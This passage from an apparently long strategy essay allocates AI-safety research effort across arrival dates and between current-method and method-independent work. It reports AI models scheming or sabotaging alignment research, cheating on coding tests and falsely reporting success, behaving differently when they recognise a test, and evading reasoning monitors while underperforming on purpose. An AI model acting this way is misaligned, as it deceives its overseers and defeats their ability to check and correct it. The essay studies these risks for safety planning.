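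| Having enough people in power with good enough values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures to reflect on values or to strike bargains between them | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Value of the future (product) | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.16 / 0.042 |

The study prints 0.14 for Taylor's last product and 0.043 for MacAskill's, but Taylor's four inputs multiply to 0.16 and MacAskill's to 0.042.

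Taylor's first row shows why the middle date comes out best. For 2027, she gives the US an 85% chance of gaining an overwhelming lead over every other country and, if that happens, a 22% chance of a coup. She gives China a 10% chance of such a lead and thinks extreme concentration of power would follow about half the time. The total risk is 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.5, or about 24%. For 2035, the chance of a US lead falls to 55%, and the chance that a coup follows falls to 10% because slower progress gives institutions more time to prevent one. China's chance of a lead rises to 30%, so the total is about 20%. For 2045, China's chance is 50%, and the total risk rises again.

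Success is worth 29% more in 2035 than in 2027 on Taylor's figures (0.27/0.21), and 54% more on MacAskill's. MacAskill thinks a very good future is far less likely than Taylor does, but the comparison depends only on how its chance changes with the date, and they differ much less about that. Someone who can lower the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should focus on the 2027 scenario instead if they can lower the risk there by more than 1.3 points on Taylor's figures, or 1.54 on MacAskill's.

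The study gives different advice to different people:

- Researchers and policymakers who already know the field and can start at once should probably focus on early dates. Skilled people will be scarcer than money if little time is left.
- Funders should focus on dates closer to 2035. It is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two, and later they may be able to pay for large amounts of safety research by AI systems under human control.
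- People who want to improve the future beyond avoiding takeover should tentatively focus on late dates such as 2045. Their work has value only if humanity avoids takeover, which Forethought thinks is more likely if AI comes late.

Greenblatt was most sympathetic to this last exception, though he doubted that such work had more leverage in late futures. Taylor and MacAskill call many of their figures "illegible guesses" and say they might have ranked 2027 highest on another day, so their formula is more useful than their numbers. A difference of 29 to 54% is also small compared with the possible differences in neglectedness, which the researchers of 2015 put anywhere from 1.4 to 30.

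### Whether current methods are safer

Forethought also gives a reason to think early arrival is less dangerous than it looks. Today's models learn from human text and so acquire a deep understanding of human values. This may make it relatively easy to train them to act on those values, although understanding values is different from acting on them. A system that learned from scratch to win strategy games would lack that understanding. Early arrival makes it more likely that transformative AI will be built by current methods, and so more likely that it will have this advantage.

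Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of takeover is 20% with current methods and 40% with new ones. If current methods account for 90% of early arrivals and 33% of late ones, as in the worked example, the risk is 22% for early arrival and 33% for late arrival. Early arrival is then riskier only if haste and lack of preparation add more than 11 percentage points to its risk. Forethought thinks they do. Someone who disagrees should give less weight to Greenblatt's argument from risk, though his arguments from neglectedness and tractability would still apply.

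### How leverage changes the weight on continuity

The worked example gives continuity a 90% chance if transformative AI arrives before 2029, 68% if it arrives from 2029 to 2036, and 33% after that. Its periods match those of *Timelines to what?*, so the multipliers can go directly into the table of 1,000 futures.

| Arrival | Futures | With current methods | Leverage | Weighted futures | Weighted, with current methods |
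|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 200 | 180 | 3 | 600 | 540 |
| 2029 to 2036 | 440 | 300 | 1 | 440 | 300 |
| After 2036 | 360 | 120 | 1/3 | 120 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 | | 1,160 | 880 |

This weighting raises continuity's share from 60% to 880/1,160, or 76%. The probability that developers will use current methods is still 60%, but those futures account for 76% of the good that extra effort can do.

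Forethought's estimates of the value of the future change the weight on continuity much less. Relative to 2027, its two sets of estimates average roughly 1, 1.4 and 0.8. The weighted totals are 200 + 616 + 288 = 1,104 futures, of which 180 + 420 + 96 = 696 have current methods, so the weight on continuity is 63%. This assumes that a unit of effort reduces the risk of takeover equally at every date. If it doesn't, we can multiply tlevin's figures, which cover how much people can reduce the risk, by Forethought's, which cover what the reduction is worth. The combined multipliers are 3, 1.4 and 0.27, and the weight on continuity is again 76%.

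Automated AI research lowers the weighted share for current methods. If it speeds up only the route through a break from those methods, the chances that current methods produce transformative AI are 75%, 60% and 46% in the three periods, which contain 240, 500 and 260 futures. With the multipliers of 3, 1 and 1/3, the weighted total is 720 + 500 + 87 = 1,307. Current methods account for 880 of this, or 67%. If automated research speeds up both routes, the share for current methods is 72%.

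| Leverage in the three periods | Chance of continuity in the three periods | Weight on continuity |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 90%, 68%, 33% | 60% |
| 3, 1, 1/3 | 90%, 68%, 33% | 76% |
| 1, 1.4, 0.8 | 90%, 68%, 33% | 63% |
| 3, 1, 1/3 | 75%, 60%, 46% | 67% |
| 3, 1, 1/3 | 82%, 57%, 30% | 72% |
| Any | 60%, 60%, 60% | 60% |

The last row leaves out the coupling. Continuity has a 60% chance whatever the date, so leverage moves effort between dates but keeps the weight on continuity at 60%. With the coupling, leverage can raise or lower that weight. For example, someone whose work on the long-term future has leverage of 1, 1.5 and 2 in the three periods should put only 55% on continuity. In the original example, the weight stays between 33% and 90% whatever the multipliers, because it is an average of the chances for the three periods.

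Ord and Greenblatt wrote before METR's November report on Anthropic. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that many people reconsidered their timelines after the report, although many remained sceptical. New forecasts change the probabilities but not the leverage. If the chance of arrival before 2029 rises from 20% to 50% and everything else stays in proportion, the weight on continuity rises from 76% to 84%.

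### Counting neglectedness twice

The multipliers of 3, 1 and 1/3 already include neglectedness and tractability. A reader who triples the first figure again because few people are preparing for early arrival counts that fact twice. Squaring all three multipliers to 9, 1 and 1/9 would raise the weight on continuity from 76% to 85% without any new evidence. Cotton-Barratt's formula helps avoid this because neglectedness is a separate factor that appears only once.

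Tractability can also overlap with the coupling. If early dates have high leverage partly because people know which methods developers will use, that advantage doesn't apply to the 20 early futures with a break. Suppose leverage is only 1 in those futures and slightly above 3 in the other 180, keeping the average at 3. The weight on continuity then rises from 76% to 79%. Also raising the multiplier for all 200 futures would count the advantage twice.

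### Planning for a single year

Ord uses Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 to illustrate the danger of planning for one date. The forecast, for AI as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, gave a 28% chance of arrival during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later. A plan suited only to the most likely term would miss 65% of the probability. Even in the table weighted by leverage, arrival before 2029 has 52% of the weight, so a plan suited only to that period would miss almost half.

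The strongest call for near-term work, *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026), came a week after METR's report. It puts the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows development. Jurkovic therefore argues that most people in AI safety who don't do technical work should try to bring about a pause or a much slower pace within 6 to 12 months, by lobbying AI companies, the state of California or, after a major incident, the federal government.

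This may be good advice for many of the people it addresses, but it would be a poor plan for the whole field even if Jurkovic's forecast is right. A median of early 2028 leaves a 50% chance of a later date. If the campaign succeeds, superintelligence will arrive later than forecast, and somebody will need to have prepared for that. The multiplier of 3 should also fall as people act on it, because early dates will become less neglected.

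Ord proposes that individuals specialise while the field as a whole covers every plausible period. Delaney's *What timelines to act on* gives the examples of policy work inside AI companies, which can matter on very short timelines, and building skills and reputation, which helps later. It would make sense for an employee of a leading AI company to prepare for transformative AI in 2027 and a first-year student to prepare for it in 2035, even if they shared the same forecast.

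## Divide research between today's systems and unknown ones

In the worked example, 76% of the good that extra effort can do comes in futures where current methods produce transformative AI. Suppose research on current methods helps only in those futures, while method-independent research helps equally in all futures. A method-independent project is then the better choice if it is more than 76% as effective as the current-methods project would be in the futures where that project helps. Using Forethought's estimates instead of tlevin's lowers both the share and the threshold to 63%.

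### Dividing a field's effort

If a whole field followed this rule, everyone would end up on the same side, even though the hundredth researcher on a problem usually adds less than the first. Cotton-Barratt accounts for these diminishing returns by assuming that each doubling of effort adds the same amount to the chance of success. If each kind of research also helps only in the futures it is meant for, the best split is 76 to 24, because the last researcher on each side then adds the same amount. This holds even if method-independent research is much slower, since a constant slowdown doesn't change how much a 1% increase in effort adds.

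In practice, most method-independent research would also be of some use with current methods. Let W be the weight on continuity, and let e be the usefulness of a unit of method-independent research under continuity, compared with a unit of current-method research. If current-method research gets a share x of the effort and method-independent research gets the rest, y, the total value is

W × ln(x + e × y) + (1 − W) × ln(y),

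which is highest when

y = (1 − W) / (1 − e), up to a maximum of 100%.

| Usefulness of method-independent research under continuity (e) | Its share of effort if W is 76% | Its share if W is 63% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | 37% |
| 0.25 | 32% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 74% |
| 0.63 | 65% | 100% |
| 0.76 | 100% | 100% |

At 0.76, method-independent research gets all the effort, which is the same bar as in the rule for a single project.

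The table assumes that current-method research is worthless after a break. If it is a fifth as useful there as method-independent research, the share for method-independent research falls by 19 percentage points when W is 76%, for example from 48% to 29%. Greenblatt's view that work aimed at early arrival transfers well to late arrival gives some support for a correction of this kind, though it concerns transfer between dates rather than between methods. A monitor built for the language models of 2028 would still help in 2040 if developers still used language models, but in the worked example current methods account for only a third of arrivals after 2036.

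Both rules also assume that the results are ready in time. In the example, arrival before 2029 has 600 of the 1,160 units of weight, so only the other 560 count for method-independent research that produces nothing before then. Current-method research that is ready at once scores 880. To match it, the method-independent research would have to be 1.57 times as effective, compared with 0.76 times if it were also ready at once.

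An individual researcher should also consider what everyone else is working on. If the right split were 76% on current methods and 24% on unknown ones, but 90% of the field already studied current methods, one more researcher would add about 2.8 times as much by studying unknown methods as by studying current ones.

### What research groups have chosen

Google DeepMind calls its strategy "anytime" in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. To be able to put safety measures in place quickly whenever they become necessary, it concentrates on measures that fit the way developers already train models. It argues that powerful AI might exist by 2030 and that approaches with stronger theoretical guarantees might not be ready by then. DeepMind leaves those approaches out of its main plan but considers them worth funding. Its examples are formal methods, the science of deep learning, and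 agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means to reason and pursue goals.

DeepMind expects that if AI progress stalls, the plan would fail without much harm, because there would be less danger to prevent. A change of paradigm would be worse, since AI could keep getting more capable while many of the planned safety measures no longer applied.

Rohin Shah, who leads DeepMind's work on AGI safety and alignment, usually plans for between three months and five years ahead. If his team weren't ready for the problems it could foresee, the options would include slowing or pausing development. He also notes that plans can go out of date quickly even without a break from current methods. Two or three years earlier, for example, researchers liked the idea of adding alignment papers to pretraining data so that models could help with the research, but opinion has since moved towards filtering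 them out.

Short planning horizons work only if new dangers become visible in time to address them. DeepMind assumes they will, because AI capabilities rarely jump when compute and research effort grow gradually. If Byrnes is right about a sudden breakthrough in brain-like AI, that assumption is wrong.

In his essay for Forethought, Ord advises being less enthusiastic about work that depends on the details of today's world, since much may have changed if transformative AI arrives late. He counts foundational research among the slow projects that can still be worthwhile. If someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, he guesses it will still be their best about half the time after they account for AI timelines.

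MIRI cut back its theoretical research partly because time was short. In a poll in autumn 2023, its researchers' median forecast put AGI nine years away. In a strategy update the following January, MIRI (2024) put policy and communication ahead of research, and said it had become more pessimistic that technical work would succeed unless policy gave the field more time. MIRI then parted ways with its Agent Foundations team. A staff member explained in the discussion of MIRI's June 2024 newsletter that the leadership no longer had enough hope in this research to keep supporting it.

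So lack of time wasn't the only reason. MIRI didn't move the effort to language models either, because it thought most of the field's work missed the core difficulties. It chose instead to campaign for an international halt, an option that dividing effort between two kinds of research leaves out.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, has kept its theoretical programme. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) explains why he came back to lead it. He sees a 20 to 30% chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman. People might then win a delay of months or years to find something better, but he thinks they would be too busy with immediate threats to start from nothing.

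ARC wants to find explanations of how a trained network produces its behaviour, use them to predict what the network will do in new situations, and use those predictions to improve its training. Christiano gives this research about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes ARC's researchers obsolete. He estimates that a few years of it would cut the risk of an AI takeover by about a fiftieth, for instance from 20% to 19.6%.

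Christiano suspects that AI will change even less on the way to broadly superhuman systems than it has since 2016. ARC's theory is about neural networks trained by gradient descent, so it is research on current methods, even though it is theoretical. But Christiano doubts that today's safety techniques will last as long as today's way of building AI. If those techniques fail in a quarter of the futures where current methods continue, they work in only 0.76 × 0.75, or 57%, of the weighted total. That makes fundamental research easier to justify, whether or not it depends on current methods.

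The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) responded to faster AI progress by expanding the mathematical work in its Safeguarded AI programme. It had planned to fund specialised machine-learning systems that would use the programme's mathematical tools. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), it dropped this part because frontier models would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway, and decided to make the tools broader and more powerful. The new plan, *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2*, describes a toolkit with which fleets of AI agents can produce software and other results that come with mathematical proofs that they meet their specifications. A likely first test is a firewall with such a proof.

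### Handing research over to AI

Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that automated researchers could continue long-term research that people leave unfinished. A half-developed theory would let people give these researchers specific directions, instead of relying more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. Nesov thinks this applies especially to agent foundations and decision theory, which have few short-term uses. The argument works even for someone who is sure that transformative AI will arrive early.

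Having AI finish the research can change the allocation considerably. In the timing example, research that was ready only from 2029 had to be 1.57 times as effective as current-method research. If AI finished it in time in half of the earlier arrivals, its score would rise by 300, from 560 to 860, and it would have to be only 1.02 times as effective. One commenter on Nesov's essay thought short timelines would still reduce the value of such research about tenfold. If it kept a tenth of its value in the earlier arrivals, it would have to be 1.42 times as effective.

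Somebody has to direct the AI to work on the theory, and another commenter expected company leaders to make that decision. A theory they don't respect would then go unused. A third replied that outsiders can direct the models as long as one leading company sells access. But companies might keep most of their computing power for their own research, or offer their strongest models only to selected customers. When progress is very fast, even a 90-day delay in access could leave outsiders with a much weaker model.

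People also need to be able to trust the AI and check its output. If the original theory is wrong, automated researchers could do a great deal of work based on a mistake. So clearly stated problems and ways to check solutions may be more useful to leave them than many partial results.

In the experiment where AI agents reduced ten alignment failures, starting them on ideas from human researchers didn't improve their results. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* concludes that such agents may not need guidance from experienced people. This is early evidence against Nesov's argument, but only for problems where a benchmark can show the agents what works. Agent foundations has no such benchmark, and the poor scores on *TASTE* suggest that models still need help choosing what to study.

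DeepMind uses the term "bootstrapping" for a broader plan in which aligned AI systems help to design and align their successors, and eventually do this better than people would. The steps below follow Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*:

1. Developers build agents that can do experimental safety research, and confirm that they aren't scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden goal.
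2. People and agents gather evidence about whether the next generation would scheme, and combine it into one estimate of the risk.
3. If the estimate is low enough, the new agents join the research and the process repeats.
4. People hand over the main responsibility once agents do every relevant task better than they do.

DeepMind stresses that bootstrapping requires an aligned model and controlling a misaligned one isn't enough. Monitoring and restricted access might stop a misaligned model from causing a catastrophe, but they wouldn't make it try its best to align the next one. The model might also sabotage the research, which would be hard to detect in work that is new and difficult to verify.

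Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, argue that the plan could fail even if no agent sabotages anything. Nobody can safely test whether a powerful AI would cause a disaster if it had the chance, so researchers have to interpret indirect evidence, and their judgement may be systematically wrong. If agents learn from human approval, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones people don't notice. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Those failures were fairly easy to catch, but failures in research with no clear right answer may not be.

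Combining the evidence is also difficult, because agents with the same weights and training data may make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three safety tests has a 10% chance of missing a scheming model. All three would miss it 0.1% of the time if their errors were independent, but 10% of the time if their errors always coincided. In the second case, assuming independence would understate the risk a hundredfold. The risk also accumulates over generations. If each handover had a 95% chance of going well, the chance of ten in a row going well would be about 60%.

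Bootstrapping is another reason to study current methods before the handover. But people will also need standards for judging safety research done by AI, and some of those standards should apply no matter how the AI works.

### Interpretability or a theory of learning agents

A researcher could work on interpretability, which studies what happens inside trained networks, or help develop a mathematical theory of learning agents.

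Interpretability can already produce useful results. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in the usual tests, but it had also become much better at recognising that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted an internal pattern associated with this recognition, the model behaved badly about 8% of the time. They derived the pattern from a single pair of prompts and didn't need to understand the whole network.

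DeepMind's interpretability team used to aim to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. Disappointed with the progress, it now prefers problems on which it can measure success and particularly values work that pays off within two to five years. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the original goal, partly because a full understanding would make it much easier to find out what is happening inside a model.

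Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected more generally in the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that planning for practical benefits steers people away from major discoveries, whose uses are nearly impossible to predict. Newton and Darwin, for example, could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. One reply was that most progress comes from smaller steps. Ngo's point supports protecting some open-ended research, but it doesn't show that such research would produce useful results before transformative AI arrives, if it arrives soon.

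In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Vanessa Kosoy describes the theoretical option. Her group wants to prove, under clearly stated assumptions, that a method for aligning AI agents works. Part of the theory concerns how learning algorithms can exploit the fact that complex patterns are made up of simpler ones. This may explain why deep learning works well on new examples, so the theory could be useful with current methods too. It may also lead to new learning algorithms that compete with deep learning, in which case the research could help cause the shift away from current methods that it was meant to prepare for.

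As an illustration, suppose interpretability is useful at once and keeps half its value after a break, since a new method might still use neural networks. With the multipliers of 3, 1 and 1/3, it scores 880 + 0.5 × 280, or 1,020. Suppose the theory is fully useful after 2036, a quarter as useful from 2029 to 2036, and a tenth as useful before 2029, when only automated researchers could finish it. It scores 120 + 110 + 60, or 290. To match a year of interpretability, a year of theory would have to be 3.5 times as valuable once complete. Without the multipliers, the scores are 800 and 490, and the required ratio falls to 1.6.

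In this case, the choice depends much more on timing and leverage than on the chance that current methods will be replaced. Even if they were certain to last, interpretability's score would rise only from 1,020 to 1,160.

Working on the theory could still be 3.5 times as valuable for some people. Kosoy's group had two researchers when it sought money for a third, who would enlarge it by half. One more person makes much less difference to a large field such as interpretability. People also vary greatly in their talent for the two kinds of work. With these numbers, most researchers should choose interpretability, and a few with unusual mathematical ability should choose the theory. Those few should start with the problem statements and proofs that would be hardest for AI to supply, and leave work that needs a lot of engineering until AI makes it easy.

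Some research falls between the two. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is looking for a theory of how training shapes a network. The institute notes that researchers observe sudden jumps in ability and regular gains from scale, but can't yet derive either from the millions of small updates that produce them. This work would suit a mathematician who expects current methods to last.

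### When to review the choice

Researchers should review how they divide their work when a frontier model lacks a feature that the work relies on. Those who monitor written reasoning had reason to do so in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary text, but concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading the reasoning. The news site Transformer quotes Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that monitorability has "no good substitute now".

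Astra also uses a new technique called recurrent depth, in which a network runs the same layers several times so it can do more computation before it writes anything. OpenAI says the loss of monitorability is mostly or entirely unrelated to this technique, but Mowshowitz doubts this in *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* (2026). If he is right, the problem may get worse as developers use the technique more heavily. Researchers who monitor written reasoning don't have to stop yet, since OpenAI still relies on such monitoring, but they should put less weight on continuity between current and future systems in their own work and more effort into methods that don't need readable text.

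Other signs should also lead to a review:

- A leading company releases a model whose weights keep changing during use. People who design tests to run once before release would then need to find ways of repeating them.
- AI agents become able to do most of a project's planned work cheaply, as ARIA expected when it cancelled its machine-learning strand.
- A deadline passes without results. Christiano thinks that if ARC's approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. DeepMind's interpretability team gives exploratory projects about two weeks before it looks for a task on which to test their findings.
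- Companies stop selling access to their strongest models. Anyone who hopes that AI will finish an unfinished theory would then need an agreement with one of those companies.
- The weight on continuity falls below the effectiveness of the best method-independent project available. A fall from 76% to 63% changes nothing for someone whose alternative is 50% as effective as their current project, but someone whose alternative is 70% as effective should switch.
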